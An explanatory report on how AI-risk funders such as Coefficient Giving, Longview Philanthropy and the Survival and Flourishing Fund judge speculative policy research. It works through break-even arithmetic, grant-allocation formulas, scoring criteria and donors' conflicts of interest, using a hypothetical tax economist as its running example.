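| Chance that the project improves the decision | Overall chance of success | Value needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 17,000 | $17 billion |
| 1% | 1 in 1,700 | $1.7 billion |
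| 5% | 1 in 330 | $330 million |

The first two probabilities are uncertain too, but a funder has something to base them on. Forecasters have published many estimates for AI scenarios, and a historian could count how often governments have rewritten their main taxes. If the true chance of the scenario is between 10 and 40 per cent, the break-even value is between about $830 million and $3.3 billion, a fourfold range compared with the fiftyfold range in the table.

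There is hardly any evidence about the last number. The experiment with Brazilian mayors found an effect of 10 percentage points, but the policy was a cheap letter that had already worked elsewhere. A plan for an economy without wages would probably do much worse, and nobody knows whether that means 5 per cent or 0.1 per cent. A funder can therefore choose whichever figure fits their existing opinion of the project without looking unreasonable.

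The calculation also leaves out possible harm. Suppose there is a 0.8 per cent chance that the project makes the decision worse by as much as it might have made it better. The net chance of improvement falls to 0.2 per cent, and the break-even value rises to $8.3 billion. If the chance of harm is greater than the chance of improvement, the project has negative expected value, and the expected loss grows with the importance of the decision.

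People can easily overlook all this when the stakes are large enough. If a better decision is worth 1 per cent of one year's world output, or $1.2 trillion, the project breaks even with a 1 in 72,000 chance of bringing it about. Nobody can distinguish a study with that chance from one with a 1 in 10 million chance. Someone could therefore claim that almost any paper about AI breaks even, including one that recommends the opposite policy.

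The same arithmetic is more useful for comparing similar projects. Two studies of how to tax an economy without wages involve the same scenario, decision and stakes, so those numbers cancel out. The funder only has to judge which study is more likely to improve the decision per dollar, and a former tax official could help with that. The comparison still wouldn't show whether either study was a better use of money than buying malaria nets.

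### How Forethought raises money

Forethought, one of the three mainly speculative organisations in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, has raised millions of dollars without a number like this. In its first year its researchers published more than 20 papers on topics such as how a small group could use AI to seize power and whether AI could produce a century of progress in a decade.

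Forethought sought $3.9 million in late 2025, according to its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025). It planned to spend $4.1 million in 2026 on about 13 full-time staff, or $5.1 million on 16 if donors were generous. It already had enough for the smaller budget until mid-December 2026. About $2.4 million of the request would have kept it going at that size until June 2027, and the rest was for growth.

In *Forethought has room for more funding*, Forethought's leader told donors that the organisation was "a high variance bet" and its research "quite hits-based", meaning that its value would probably come from a few big successes. The post also said it was unclear how to make a back-of-the-envelope calculation for the work. Forethought added in a comment on the post that the impact of its work was hard to estimate quantitatively.

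Donors gave Forethought $5.2 million in twelve months, according to its Manifund proposal, *Research on how to navigate the transition*. Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy had both evaluated Forethought and were recommending it to other donors. But Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Good Ventures, a very large donor, and had recently confirmed that Forethought didn't fit Good Ventures' preferences at the time. Forethought's leader couldn't give the reasons, but noted that the refusal hadn't changed Coefficient Giving's recommendation. Forethought therefore relied mainly on private donors who already shared its outlook, and few of them gave enough to easily make up for the lack of Good Ventures money.

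In 2024, Good Ventures withdrew from several areas that made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking and largely stopped entering new ones. It said at the time that working on so many subjects had stretched it too thin, and that it wanted to concentrate on strategies its leaders felt more "bought in" to. It added that the decision was not a judgement on the value of the affected groups' work. In October 2025 it became open to research on digital minds and agreed to consider some big-picture work on the future case by case, but Forethought still didn't qualify that autumn.

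If Good Ventures turned Forethought down for similar reasons, a better estimate of the research's value might not have helped. Suppose that handling a controversial $1 million grant costs a foundation's leaders another $500,000 worth of time and trouble. That would raise the break-even value in the earlier calculation from $1.7 billion to $2.5 billion. The increase is small compared with the range in the table, but the added cost might still decide the matter because the leaders are sure to bear it and can only guess at the benefit.

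### Two funds that closed

The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 and mostly made small grants to individuals and new projects. It said it wanted to fund policy analysis, but in 2022 a policy specialist who had applied to it complained that it hardly ever funded projects that tried to influence policy. The specialist knew of only two such grants and five rejected applications. Some applicants reported that the fund had warned of serious risks without explaining them, and its staff admitted that they held policy work to a higher standard than other grants. The specialist accepted that this evidence was circumstantial, since the rejected projects may have been poor.

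Habryka replied that he was probably the fund's biggest sceptic of policy work. He didn't think it had produced any real successes for the long-term future, so he asked applicants how they would overcome the obstacles that had stopped others. The specialist, who admitted to being biased on this point, answered that the fund's own 2019 grant to a cross-party group in the British Parliament had led to better national policy on risk. Two well-informed people couldn't agree on whether a finished project had worked, even though its supporters had published impact reports and outsiders had reviewed it.

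The fund gave away $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, but Manifund found only $1.2 million in grants in the fund's public records for 2025. The number of grants fell from 100–200 a year to 20. The fund still had about $3.7 million to distribute when it closed in August 2026, so a lack of money can't be the main reason for the decline.

One of its managers gave several reasons in *Closing the LTFF*. Other funders had entered the field, and the managers had other work that seemed more valuable. Another reason was that the grants this manager was most excited about often created the most legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which hosted the fund. These included grants to individuals, to companies and to work close to policy and non-partisan advocacy. Others threatened the Centre's reputation. Over time the manager began to consider only grants the Centre could comfortably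 handle.

Policy-related friction was therefore only part of the reason for the closure, but it suggests that some unusual projects may never have reached the point where anyone estimated their value. The fund's replacement may be more welcoming. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the new fund promises to make early, fast grants and tolerate failure, and its main subjects include the governance of a world with human-level AI.

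Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund, which made $15.9 million in grants in 2025, also closed in 2026, on 30 March. It paid for research and tools that help people put probabilities on future events and check them against what happened. In its February notice, Coefficient Giving said it would keep reviewing applications for a planned $8 million to $10 million in grants for AI forecasting and reasoning tools, but expected to fund fewer projects than it had announced. It gave no reason for the closure in its closing notice, and said it would continue to make key forecasting grants through other funds.

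Forecasts are much easier to grade than policy plans. If a forecaster gives many events a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent of them should happen. But an accurate forecast has practical value only if it improves a decision, and that improvement is as hard to observe for a forecast as for a tax study. After the fund closed, a forecaster who had once ranked first on the website Manifold published *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. The post gave a rough estimate that donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most beneficial uses of money and time, had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting with no demonstrably better decisions as a result. The Swift Centre, one of the organisations in the post, replied that it had never received the millions attributed to it.

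Rosenberg shared many of these concerns. He argued that people should compare his institute with think tanks such as GovAI, whose benefits are also spread thinly over many decisions. Most attempts to measure think tanks' impact had disappointed him, he said, though he believed better ones were possible. In the one example of impact he could give publicly, participants in a tournament run by his institute predicted that AI systems would soon master most existing tests of their abilities, which partly inspired a call from Coefficient Giving for better tests.

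### What can replace a measured result

Since nobody can measure the final benefit in time, funders rely on other evidence, such as a track record. Forethought's *Donate* page cites the early work of thinkers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, which helped start today's efforts to reduce the risks of AI. Their example shows that speculative research can be very influential, but not how often it is, because nobody keeps a list of similar thinkers whose ideas had no influence.

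An organisation's own record is more relevant, but it depends largely on who worked there. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers retired its name partly because they thought its record reflected the judgement of particular people. Giving What We Can, which helps donors choose where to give, similarly concluded in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it couldn't use its evaluation of the old fund to decide whether to rely on the new one. In a field where results take a decade, the staff who produced them may have left before a funder can reward them with a grant.

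Expert endorsements can help donors who lack the time or knowledge to judge the work, and experts may have seen confidential evidence. But endorsements often depend on one another. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher with a budget to give away through Manifund, supported Forethought in 2025 although he hadn't engaged much with its work. He explained that people he respected thought well of it and that Open Philanthropy and Longview had spoken positively about it. Forethought's donation page quotes his praise, marked as part of a longer comment, next to praise from a Longview programme officer. A donor who treats the two endorsements as independent is partly counting Longview's opinion twice.

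Testimony from people who use the research is more direct. Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher, wrote under Forethought's proposal that its work had been among the biggest influences on his own, and had led him and some of his collaborators to several subjects they hadn't considered or prioritised. He can tell that his plans changed, but it is much harder for him to know whether he would have found those subjects anyway, or whether they will prove more useful than what he would otherwise have studied. People who learned nothing from the papers also have little reason to write in.

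An idea can sometimes be traced from a paper to a decision. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours told Forethought that its research was one of the main influences on a new ranking of the world's most pressing problems, which puts extreme concentration of power second. This is good evidence of influence because it comes from the organisation that made the decision. But the two organisations were already closely connected, since William MacAskill helped to found 80,000 Hours and is one of Forethought's leaders. There are also several steps between changing a ranking and preventing a coup.

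A commenter, Serhat, made a similar criticism under the proposal in 2026. Serhat pointed out that one Forethought paper, on whether AI could rapidly accelerate its own development, relies on an estimate of the returns to research of 0.8 to 2.4. The model predicts explosive progress at one end of that range but not at the other. Serhat asked what independently verifiable outcomes would show that Forethought's research was working, and what findings would convince Forethought that a major part of the work was wrong.

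Nobody can verify that a coup would have happened without Forethought's research. But Forethought could say in advance which nearer-term decisions it hopes to influence and by when. It already works with AI companies on safeguards against attempts to seize power, so it might predict that at least one of them will test its models for secret loyalties by the end of 2027. Donors would learn something if none did, but if one did, they would still need evidence that Forethought influenced the decision and that the test was useful.

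Staged grants let a funder learn before spending the full amount. Suppose the first stage of a $1 million study costs $200,000 and the funder continues with three studies in ten. The average cost of each study begun is $200,000 + 0.3 × $800,000, or $440,000, so the same budget starts more than twice as many studies as it would if each were fully funded. After the first stage, the funder can see whether the team works well and whether tax officials find the draft credible, but still won't know whether wages will collapse. Staging also encourages researchers to produce something impressive before the review, such as a popular essay, when drafting legislation might be a better use of those months.

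The last approach is to accept that most projects will fail. In the 2016 essay that introduced hits-based giving, Karnofsky wrote for Open Philanthropy that a few enormous successes might account for much of philanthropy's impact and make up for many failures. The organisation was willing to support work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail. Coefficient Giving still takes this approach, and argues that an idea with strong evidence, expert agreement and obvious appeal has probably already found funding. That is a good reason not to insist on proof, but worthless ideas also lack evidence and expert support, and Coefficient Giving admits it can't say with certainty how best to find hits.

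A lack of successes reveals very little about the value of research as speculative as the $1 million project above. A funder who backed 100 such projects, each with an independent 0.06 per cent chance of success, would have a 94 per cent chance of seeing no successes. If the projects all concerned the same decision, the chance would be 96 per cent. A worthless set of projects would also produce no successes. A funder who began with even odds that the 100 projects were as good as the calculation assumed would therefore still put the chance at about 48 per cent after seeing none succeed. The critic of forecasting argues that a funder who relies on hits must stop when none appear. This is sensible if hits should be common enough to have shown up by now, but not when the research is this speculative.

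*How many hits does hits based giving get?* proposed a study to count the successes of hits-based giving. For speculative policy research, it would make more sense to count earlier steps, such as how often an official asks for a study or a bill uses its wording. These steps happen often enough for a funder to compare projects within a few years, but counting them is useful only if they tend to lead to better decisions.

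## How funders decide what to support

Counting early steps helps funders judge work they already support, but they choose that work in different ways. Some specialist AI-risk funders publish criteria and invite anyone to apply, or call for proposals on one theme. Others let several evaluators divide a sum by formula, seek out people to fund, or follow an adviser's recommendations. A speculative project that one funder rejects within a week could do well with another.

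A hypothetical economist who has left her university asks for $300,000 to spend two years studying how a rich country could raise revenue once machines do most paid work. She plans to finish with a draft tax bill. She has published good work on consumption taxes but nothing on AI.

### An open call with published criteria

Coefficient Giving accepted applications to its AI governance call from individuals and organisations in any country until January 2026. Applicants began with an expression of interest that took about an hour, and staff aimed to answer within three weeks. Successful applicants then wrote a full proposal, which took another two to six hours. If staff liked the proposal, one of them investigated the project and worked out a final budget with the applicant. Coefficient Giving published six main criteria:

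- **Theory of change:** whether the project has a plausible way to make a global catastrophe from AI less likely or less severe.
- **Track record:** whether the applicant has managed similar work or shows promise.
- **Strategic judgment:** whether the applicant makes sensible decisions under uncertainty and explains the reasoning openly.
- **Project risks:** whether the applicant has identified the most important ways the project could fail or do harm.
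- **Cost-effectiveness:** whether the budget is reasonable, including the time the project takes from other people.
- **Scale:** first grants were usually $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, with a possible renewal after that.

Staff judged expressions of interest mainly on theory of change, track record and strategic judgment. The economist would probably have failed at this stage, because a government running short of money isn't obviously a global catastrophe. Her low budget wouldn't have helped much, since staff examined costs mainly in full proposals. It might have counted against her, because Coefficient Giving wanted projects costing less than $200,000 a year to try other funders first.

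Coefficient Giving also preferred researchers at think tanks or academic labs, which can help plan a project and bring it to readers. It was open to independent researchers too, so her lack of an institution wouldn't have ruled her out.

Funders have a good reason to prefer institutions to individual researchers. Proposals that governments adopted in past crises usually came from people with relationships inside government, and a think tank has more of these relationships than an economist working alone. But this preference also directs money towards questions that institutions already study, and universities give economists little credit for studying an economy without wages.

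### Calls on a single theme

Longview Philanthropy judged proposals for its call on extreme power concentration by almost the same criteria, but would probably have been more open to the economist. It asked for a 300-word proposal, a budget and CVs. It wanted projects on a specific way AI could concentrate power, or a specific defence against it, and said general work on AI safety or existing inequality was outside its scope. It excluded anything partisan or meant to influence elections.

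Longview also told applicants not to fixate on what AI could do in mid-2026, and to consider at least what would happen if progress continued through the rest of the decade. Economics journals usually reward the opposite. A careful study of how chatbots had affected wages so far would have been a poor fit for Longview's call, however good its data.

Taxation came under a priority area called political economy. Longview worries that a government might rely on income from AI, as some states rely on oil, and so stop depending on its citizens. The economist could therefore have asked which taxes would preserve that dependence. A consumption tax does so to some extent, because it raises money only if people have money to spend. A large public shareholding in AI companies might not, since the government would receive dividends even if most citizens were poor. Longview also wanted applicants to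 consider how others could misuse their results, and a plan for a state-run AI fund would need to address that risk.

She would have had to change her timetable too. Longview typically offered 6 to 18 months of funding and preferred results within months, so she might have proposed a one-year study with a first paper after four months. Or she could have applied for career funding, whose intended applicants included economists interested in taxation and redistribution. It usually paid for about three months and didn't require a finished research plan.

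Astralis Foundation's call for proposals on middle powers, which it ran with Macroscopic, would have pushed the study in a different direction. The foundation planned to make most grants between $100,000 and $2 million and to reach a final decision within eight weeks. Its six advisers included Markus Anderljung, lead author of the 2023 paper on compute thresholds, and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. A study of how Britain would replace its wage taxes might have shown British officials what is at stake for them. But the call was about making the AI transition safe, so a proposal to study whether countries could use taxes on foreign AI services to bargain for safety measures would have been stronger.

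Coefficient Giving's call on global health and wellbeing was closer to her subject, provided she was willing to study poorer countries. Mousa explained that, because the scenarios were so uncertain, the programme gave priority to getting people to work on important parts of the problem over funding projects specified in advance. This would suit a capable economist who is new to AI. Proposals still had to explain clearly how the research would lead to real-world benefits.

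The economist could therefore have turned one idea into three quite different studies, depending on the funder. That isn't necessarily bad, because a funder's questions can improve a vague plan. But all these calls had closed by late October 2026, so if she had thought of the study in November, she couldn't have applied to any of them, however good the study was.

### Several evaluators and a formula

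The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the S-process, which lets evaluators allocate money jointly even when they disagree. Applicants usually start by requesting a Speculation Grant, which any of about 40 people can quickly approve from a personal budget of $400,000 to $500,000. Manifund reports that receiving a Speculation Grant guarantees a place in the next main round, and that more than 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one.

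In the main round, each evaluator estimates how valuable an extra dollar would be to each applicant. This value normally falls as the applicant receives more. As the Survival and Flourishing Fund describes it, software then takes the evaluators in turn, each time giving some money to the applicant for whom that evaluator thinks the next dollar would be most valuable. The evaluators vote on which applications to discuss, talk about the results, and change their estimates. The funder separately states how much they value letting each evaluator direct an extra dollar, and can adjust the final grants.

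Suppose a funder gives two evaluators $300,000 each, and the software distributes the money in steps of $100,000. Evaluator A is an economist, and evaluator B used to run campaigns. The table shows how much each values an applicant's first, second and third $100,000.

| Applicant | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Tax study | 10, 7, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Audit institute | 8, 6, 4 | 9, 7, 5 |
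| Campaign group | 2, 1, 0 | 8, 7, 3 |

A goes first and gives $100,000 to the tax study, a grant A values at 10. B gives $100,000 to the audit institute, a grant B values at 9. A now values the institute's next $100,000 at only 6, so A gives the tax study another $100,000, which A values at 7. B then gives $100,000 to the campaign group (valued at 8), A gives $100,000 to the audit institute (6), and B gives the campaign group another $100,000 (7). Each applicant ends up with $200,000.

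If the software averaged the two evaluators' values instead, the audit institute would get $300,000, the campaign group $200,000 and the tax study $100,000. The economist's money would last 8 months instead of 16. If both evaluators had to approve every grant, she would get nothing.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* explains that the S-Process is meant to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, even if the others aren't. That suits speculative research, because experts disagree so much about the scenarios it studies. The drawback is that an evaluator who thinks a study would do harm can't stop another from funding it, and can only try to change the other's mind during the discussion.

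The 2025 results show how much evaluators disagree. The Survival and Flourishing Fund divided its evaluators into a main group of six and two groups of three, one concerned with freedom and the other with fairness. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute got $1,561,000 of its $1,607,000 from the freedom group, $46,000 from the main group and nothing from the fairness group.

The software also acted as an extra evaluator, using the average of everyone's estimates. GovAI received $431,000 of its $756,000 this way, although the main group gave it nothing. This simulated evaluator directed about 10 per cent of the money in 2025 and 16 per cent in 2026. If its share keeps growing, the process will increasingly favour organisations that many evaluators quite like over a study that only one of them loves.

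The economist wouldn't need an institution, because a registered charity could receive the grant for her. In 2025 the fund recommended $202,000 and $230,000 for research led by two individuals, with charities receiving the money. She might struggle with the fund's matching pledges, though, which require recipients to raise donations from other people, because a well-known think tank can find donors much more easily than she can. About 28 per cent of the money recommended that year carried this condition, and applicants who accepted it got a better score.

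A few evaluators can also end up with much of the influence. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it sends every eligible application to every group, so a group's share isn't limited by how many people apply to it. In 2026 the fund expected the freedom group to recommend $2 million to $4 million, but the group recommended $31 million, about half of the round. An applicant's chances therefore depended heavily on whether one of that group's three evaluators was interested.

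Lightcone Commons offers any large donor a similar process. Applicants have to answer only four questions, which cover what they are working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and practical details. Evaluators can also recommend someone who never applied. Donors can see every application and nearly all the evaluations before they commit money.

When several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. If one donor is giving $10 million and another $5 million, and both want to fund the $300,000 tax study, the first pays $200,000 and the second pays $100,000. This mostly avoids the usual problem with funding a public good, because neither donor gains much by waiting for the other to pay.

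Evaluators receive a fee of 2 per cent of the money donors entrust to them, on top of the grants, and Lightcone Commons takes another 3 per cent. The tax study would earn its evaluator $6,000, while a $3 million grant to an institute would earn $60,000 but probably wouldn't take ten times as long to check. The fee therefore gives evaluators a reason to prefer large grants, though donors who notice can move their money to another evaluator. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, thezvi, one of the evaluators, accepts that people could game the formula to some extent but thinks others would notice.

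Making grants quickly also has risks. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which depended on the fortune of a cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed, let many individuals give away its money with little oversight. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026), another Lightcone Commons evaluator, worried that the field might be returning to that approach, and asked which grants had been most harmful and what Lightcone Commons could do better.

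### Funders who go looking

A funder that waits for applications will miss work nobody has thought of proposing. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation, which has accident investigators, and medicine, which has regulators of drug trials. It describes talented founders as the main thing missing. The programme accepts submissions from the public, but it also uses talent scouts and offers a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder.

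Promising candidates send a proposal and then have a short meeting with staff, who aim to decide quickly. The smallest grants pay for 9 to 18 months of testing an idea and building a team. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists machine learning, security, auditing and running companies among the backgrounds it is especially excited about, but not law, economics or government experience.

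The economist could apply without first setting up an organisation, but software filters out submissions that aren't directly related to catastrophic risks from AI. She would need a different project to pass the filter, such as a team that plans how governments would keep paying people and running essential services during a sudden AI crisis. Such a team might be more useful than her study, but she may not have the skills or the desire to run it.

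Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors. It designs personal strategies for people who give at least $1 million a year, and runs private funds for those who give more than $100,000. Its staff find most projects themselves, investigate them and recommend them to donors. Longview says reports on the private funds go only to donors, which lets those funds support riskier or confidential work.

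That confidentiality could help a researcher who advises a government in private, but it also keeps applicants from finding out what Longview's donors have rejected, or why. Longview is closing its public fund, which published an annual report and gave six grants in 2025 with $1.5 million from 2,171 donors. The economist can't apply to the private funds, so she would need someone at Longview to come across her work and a donor to like it.

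Her best prospects may be smaller funders that support individuals. The GTR AI Safety Fund, which the German investor Jan Beckers launched in September 2026, supports people at any career stage and covers power concentration, among other subjects. Manifund reports that the fund asks for a CV and a proposal of one to three pages, and aims to respond within 21 days. BlueDot offers up to $200,000 to people moving into full-time work on AI safety, and the Transformative AI Fund could pay for her first year. She would still have to persuade each funder that taxation falls within its scope, but none would object that her request was too small.

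### Whether grantmakers have the right experience

Green-Lowe, whose advocacy group CAIP closed for lack of money, thinks that AI-risk funders choose badly because they employ too few experts in political advocacy. In mid-2025 he used LinkedIn and the funders' websites to look up staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He found one clear expert in political advocacy, five borderline cases, including posts that Longview was still filling, and ten people with a little political experience.

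He counted each borderline case as half a political expert and each of the ten as 15 per cent of one, for a total of five. Similar rules gave 19 people with a background in academic-style research, or 3.8 for every political expert. If all five borderline cases were political experts, the ratio would be 2.2. If they were all researchers, it would be 8.6. Researchers outnumber political experts either way, but the range is too wide for the exact ratio to mean much.

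Green-Lowe infers that researchers fund other researchers because they find research familiar. He has some direct evidence that expertise was limited, since one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators told CAIP that they weren't a Washington insider and had mainly relied on what people there told them. But if most people in a field are researchers, most of its grantmakers will be too, even if nobody is biased. American tax law also discourages donors from funding lobbyists. Green-Lowe also has a personal stake in the question, because at least four of the five funders had turned CAIP down.

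His count is also out of date. By November 2026 Coefficient Giving alone had 43 people on AI teams, according to Manifund. For the tax study, the most useful addition would be a former finance ministry official, rather than a lobbyist or an AI researcher, because the official could tell whether the proposed bill would work. Funders can hire such people for a few days, and both Coefficient Giving and Astralis have arranged for outside advisers.

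Green-Lowe also argues that these funders lack written rules for scoring applications. He once helped run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties, where federal law required a published scoring system. A housing programme could get up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Applicants could largely work out their own scores. When he asked a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund about formal criteria, the manager replied that no functional fund in the world had them.

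Coefficient Giving and Longview publish criteria in their calls but not how much weight each criterion has, and both warned that most applicants would get no feedback. Open Philanthropy's letter rejecting CAIP mentioned CAIP's lobbying record and political aptitude but gave no scores. Green-Lowe could connect the letter to at most three of the six published criteria.

At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager scored each application from −5 to +5, and others could add their own scores. The fund approved applications whose average score was high enough, most recently above 2.9. But a single overall score doesn't show an applicant what to improve. Averaging also penalises projects that divide opinion. An application with scores of 5, 3 and 0 would average 2.7 and be rejected, even though one manager gave it the highest possible score.

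Funders would still need to use judgment with a more detailed scoring system. Suppose a funder scores the tax study and an established institute's study of AI audits on five criteria, each worth up to 5 points.

| Criterion | Tax study | Audit study |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of change | 2 | 4 |
| Track record | 2 | 5 |
| Strategic judgment | 4 | 3 |
| Project risks | 4 | 3 |
| Cost-effectiveness | 5 | 2 |
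| Total | 17 | 17 |

The audit study wins 21 to 19 if theory of change counts double, but the tax study wins 22 to 19 if cost-effectiveness does. The result depends on the weights, and funders cannot yet determine the right weights from evidence about past grants. In homelessness services, by contrast, evaluators can measure results directly by counting apartments.

Scoring would still be useful, because the economist could see before applying that her theory of change was the problem. Green-Lowe would also let funders overrule a score if they wrote down why. After a few years, a funder could check whether the projects it had chosen against the score did better than the others. One grantmaker objected that applicants would chase points, for example by holding useless meetings with congressional staff. That risk is real for an advocacy group that needs its funding renewed, but much smaller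 for a single study whose author gains nothing from extra meetings.

### What went wrong in the 2026 round

Formal procedures can also fail. The Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted that its 2026 round had gone badly in some respects. In September Ethan Ashkie, who heads the company that runs the rounds, wrote that the process had caused confusion, delays and "backlash from some Evaluators". According to Manifund's account of his statement, the company also didn't process some applications that evaluators had recommended.

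The company asked a panel of nine outside organisations for a positive, negative or neutral opinion on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose benefits and harms were in dispute. It later explained that the panel had no power to decide anything, and that the company's earlier messages had wrongly said the panel could approve or veto grants.

A panel like this could correct a weakness of the S-process, in which one enthusiastic evaluator can fund a project that others consider harmful. But its members may have conflicts of interest. Three of the four members the company has named (the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation) were recommended for about $2 million in total in the 2025 round. An organisation that hopes for another grant has a reason to be critical of its rivals or polite about the funder's favourites. Five other members remain anonymous, so outsiders can't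 check them for conflicts.

The company also said it didn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. In October the fund publicly withdrew its recommendation for one researcher because of his public statements. Rules like these mainly affect campaigners, but they could also discourage a scholar from studying a contentious question, such as when a government should seize an AI company. A clear public standard would reduce that risk, because applicants could see that the subject itself was acceptable.

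### Where the money comes from

Most large AI-risk funders have some financial connection to AI, and they handle it in different ways. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies, their employees, governments or political parties active in AI policy. It has more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant. It can therefore fund research that would cost AI companies a lot of money without upsetting a donor who works for one. However, it has to refuse donations from these companies' employees, many of whom are now becoming rich. It also concentrates on Asia and Europe, so it is less likely to support research on American domestic policy.

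Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures donate their stakes in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. The foundation says Coefficient Giving expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. Donating the stakes removes the obvious conflict of interest but perhaps leaves a faint one, because a policy that reduced the companies' value would hurt a charity that Coefficient Giving also supports.

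The rule doesn't cover the personal fortunes behind the grants. In *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, Shapira, one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators in 2026, describes Jaan Tallinn as one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. Despite this holding, Tallinn favours speed limits and liability laws that could reduce the company's profits. He might be less interested in a study that found such restrictions unnecessary, though his evaluators disagree with one another enough that one of them might still support it.

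Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have a lot of their wealth in AI. He asks what would happen if leading AI companies lost 80 per cent of their value within two years. One commenter reported an estimate from the AI model Claude that the chance of this was 10 per cent. A donor with half their wealth in those companies would lose 40 per cent of their total wealth. Several funders could then cut their grants at the same time, so having many donors offers less protection than it seems. Another commenter suggested that the cuts might not matter much, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI had stalled. This seems less true of research on taxation, since a crash would leave governments short of revenue.

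The OpenAI Foundation has the closest connection, since it owns a large stake in OpenAI and one of OpenAI's founders runs the foundation's work on AI safety. It takes no applications for that work and, as of November 2026, hadn't published a list of its grants, so outsiders can't tell whether it avoids questions that would be awkward for OpenAI, such as how to break up a dominant AI company. Publishing the list would be an easy way to address some of these doubts.

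Grant conditions can also exclude the practical part of policy research. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a Cooperative AI Foundation call whose funders include Google DeepMind, prohibits lobbying and efforts to influence legislation. Many charities impose similar limits for legal reasons, so the restriction need not reflect a company's wishes. But under these terms the economist might have to leave out her draft bill, the part a finance ministry could use most quickly. Longview's call, by contrast, offered career funding to legal scholars who wanted to draft model laws.

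Her study could also conflict with donors' financial interests. If she concluded that governments should tax AI profits heavily, the tax would fall on Tallinn, probably on Moskovitz, and on the OpenAI Foundation's main asset. There is no evidence that any of them has rejected research for this reason, and Longview invited new ideas about taxation and redistribution. Still, few other AI policies would cost so many of the field's donors money at once, and a funder without AI shares would be a better judge of her conclusion.
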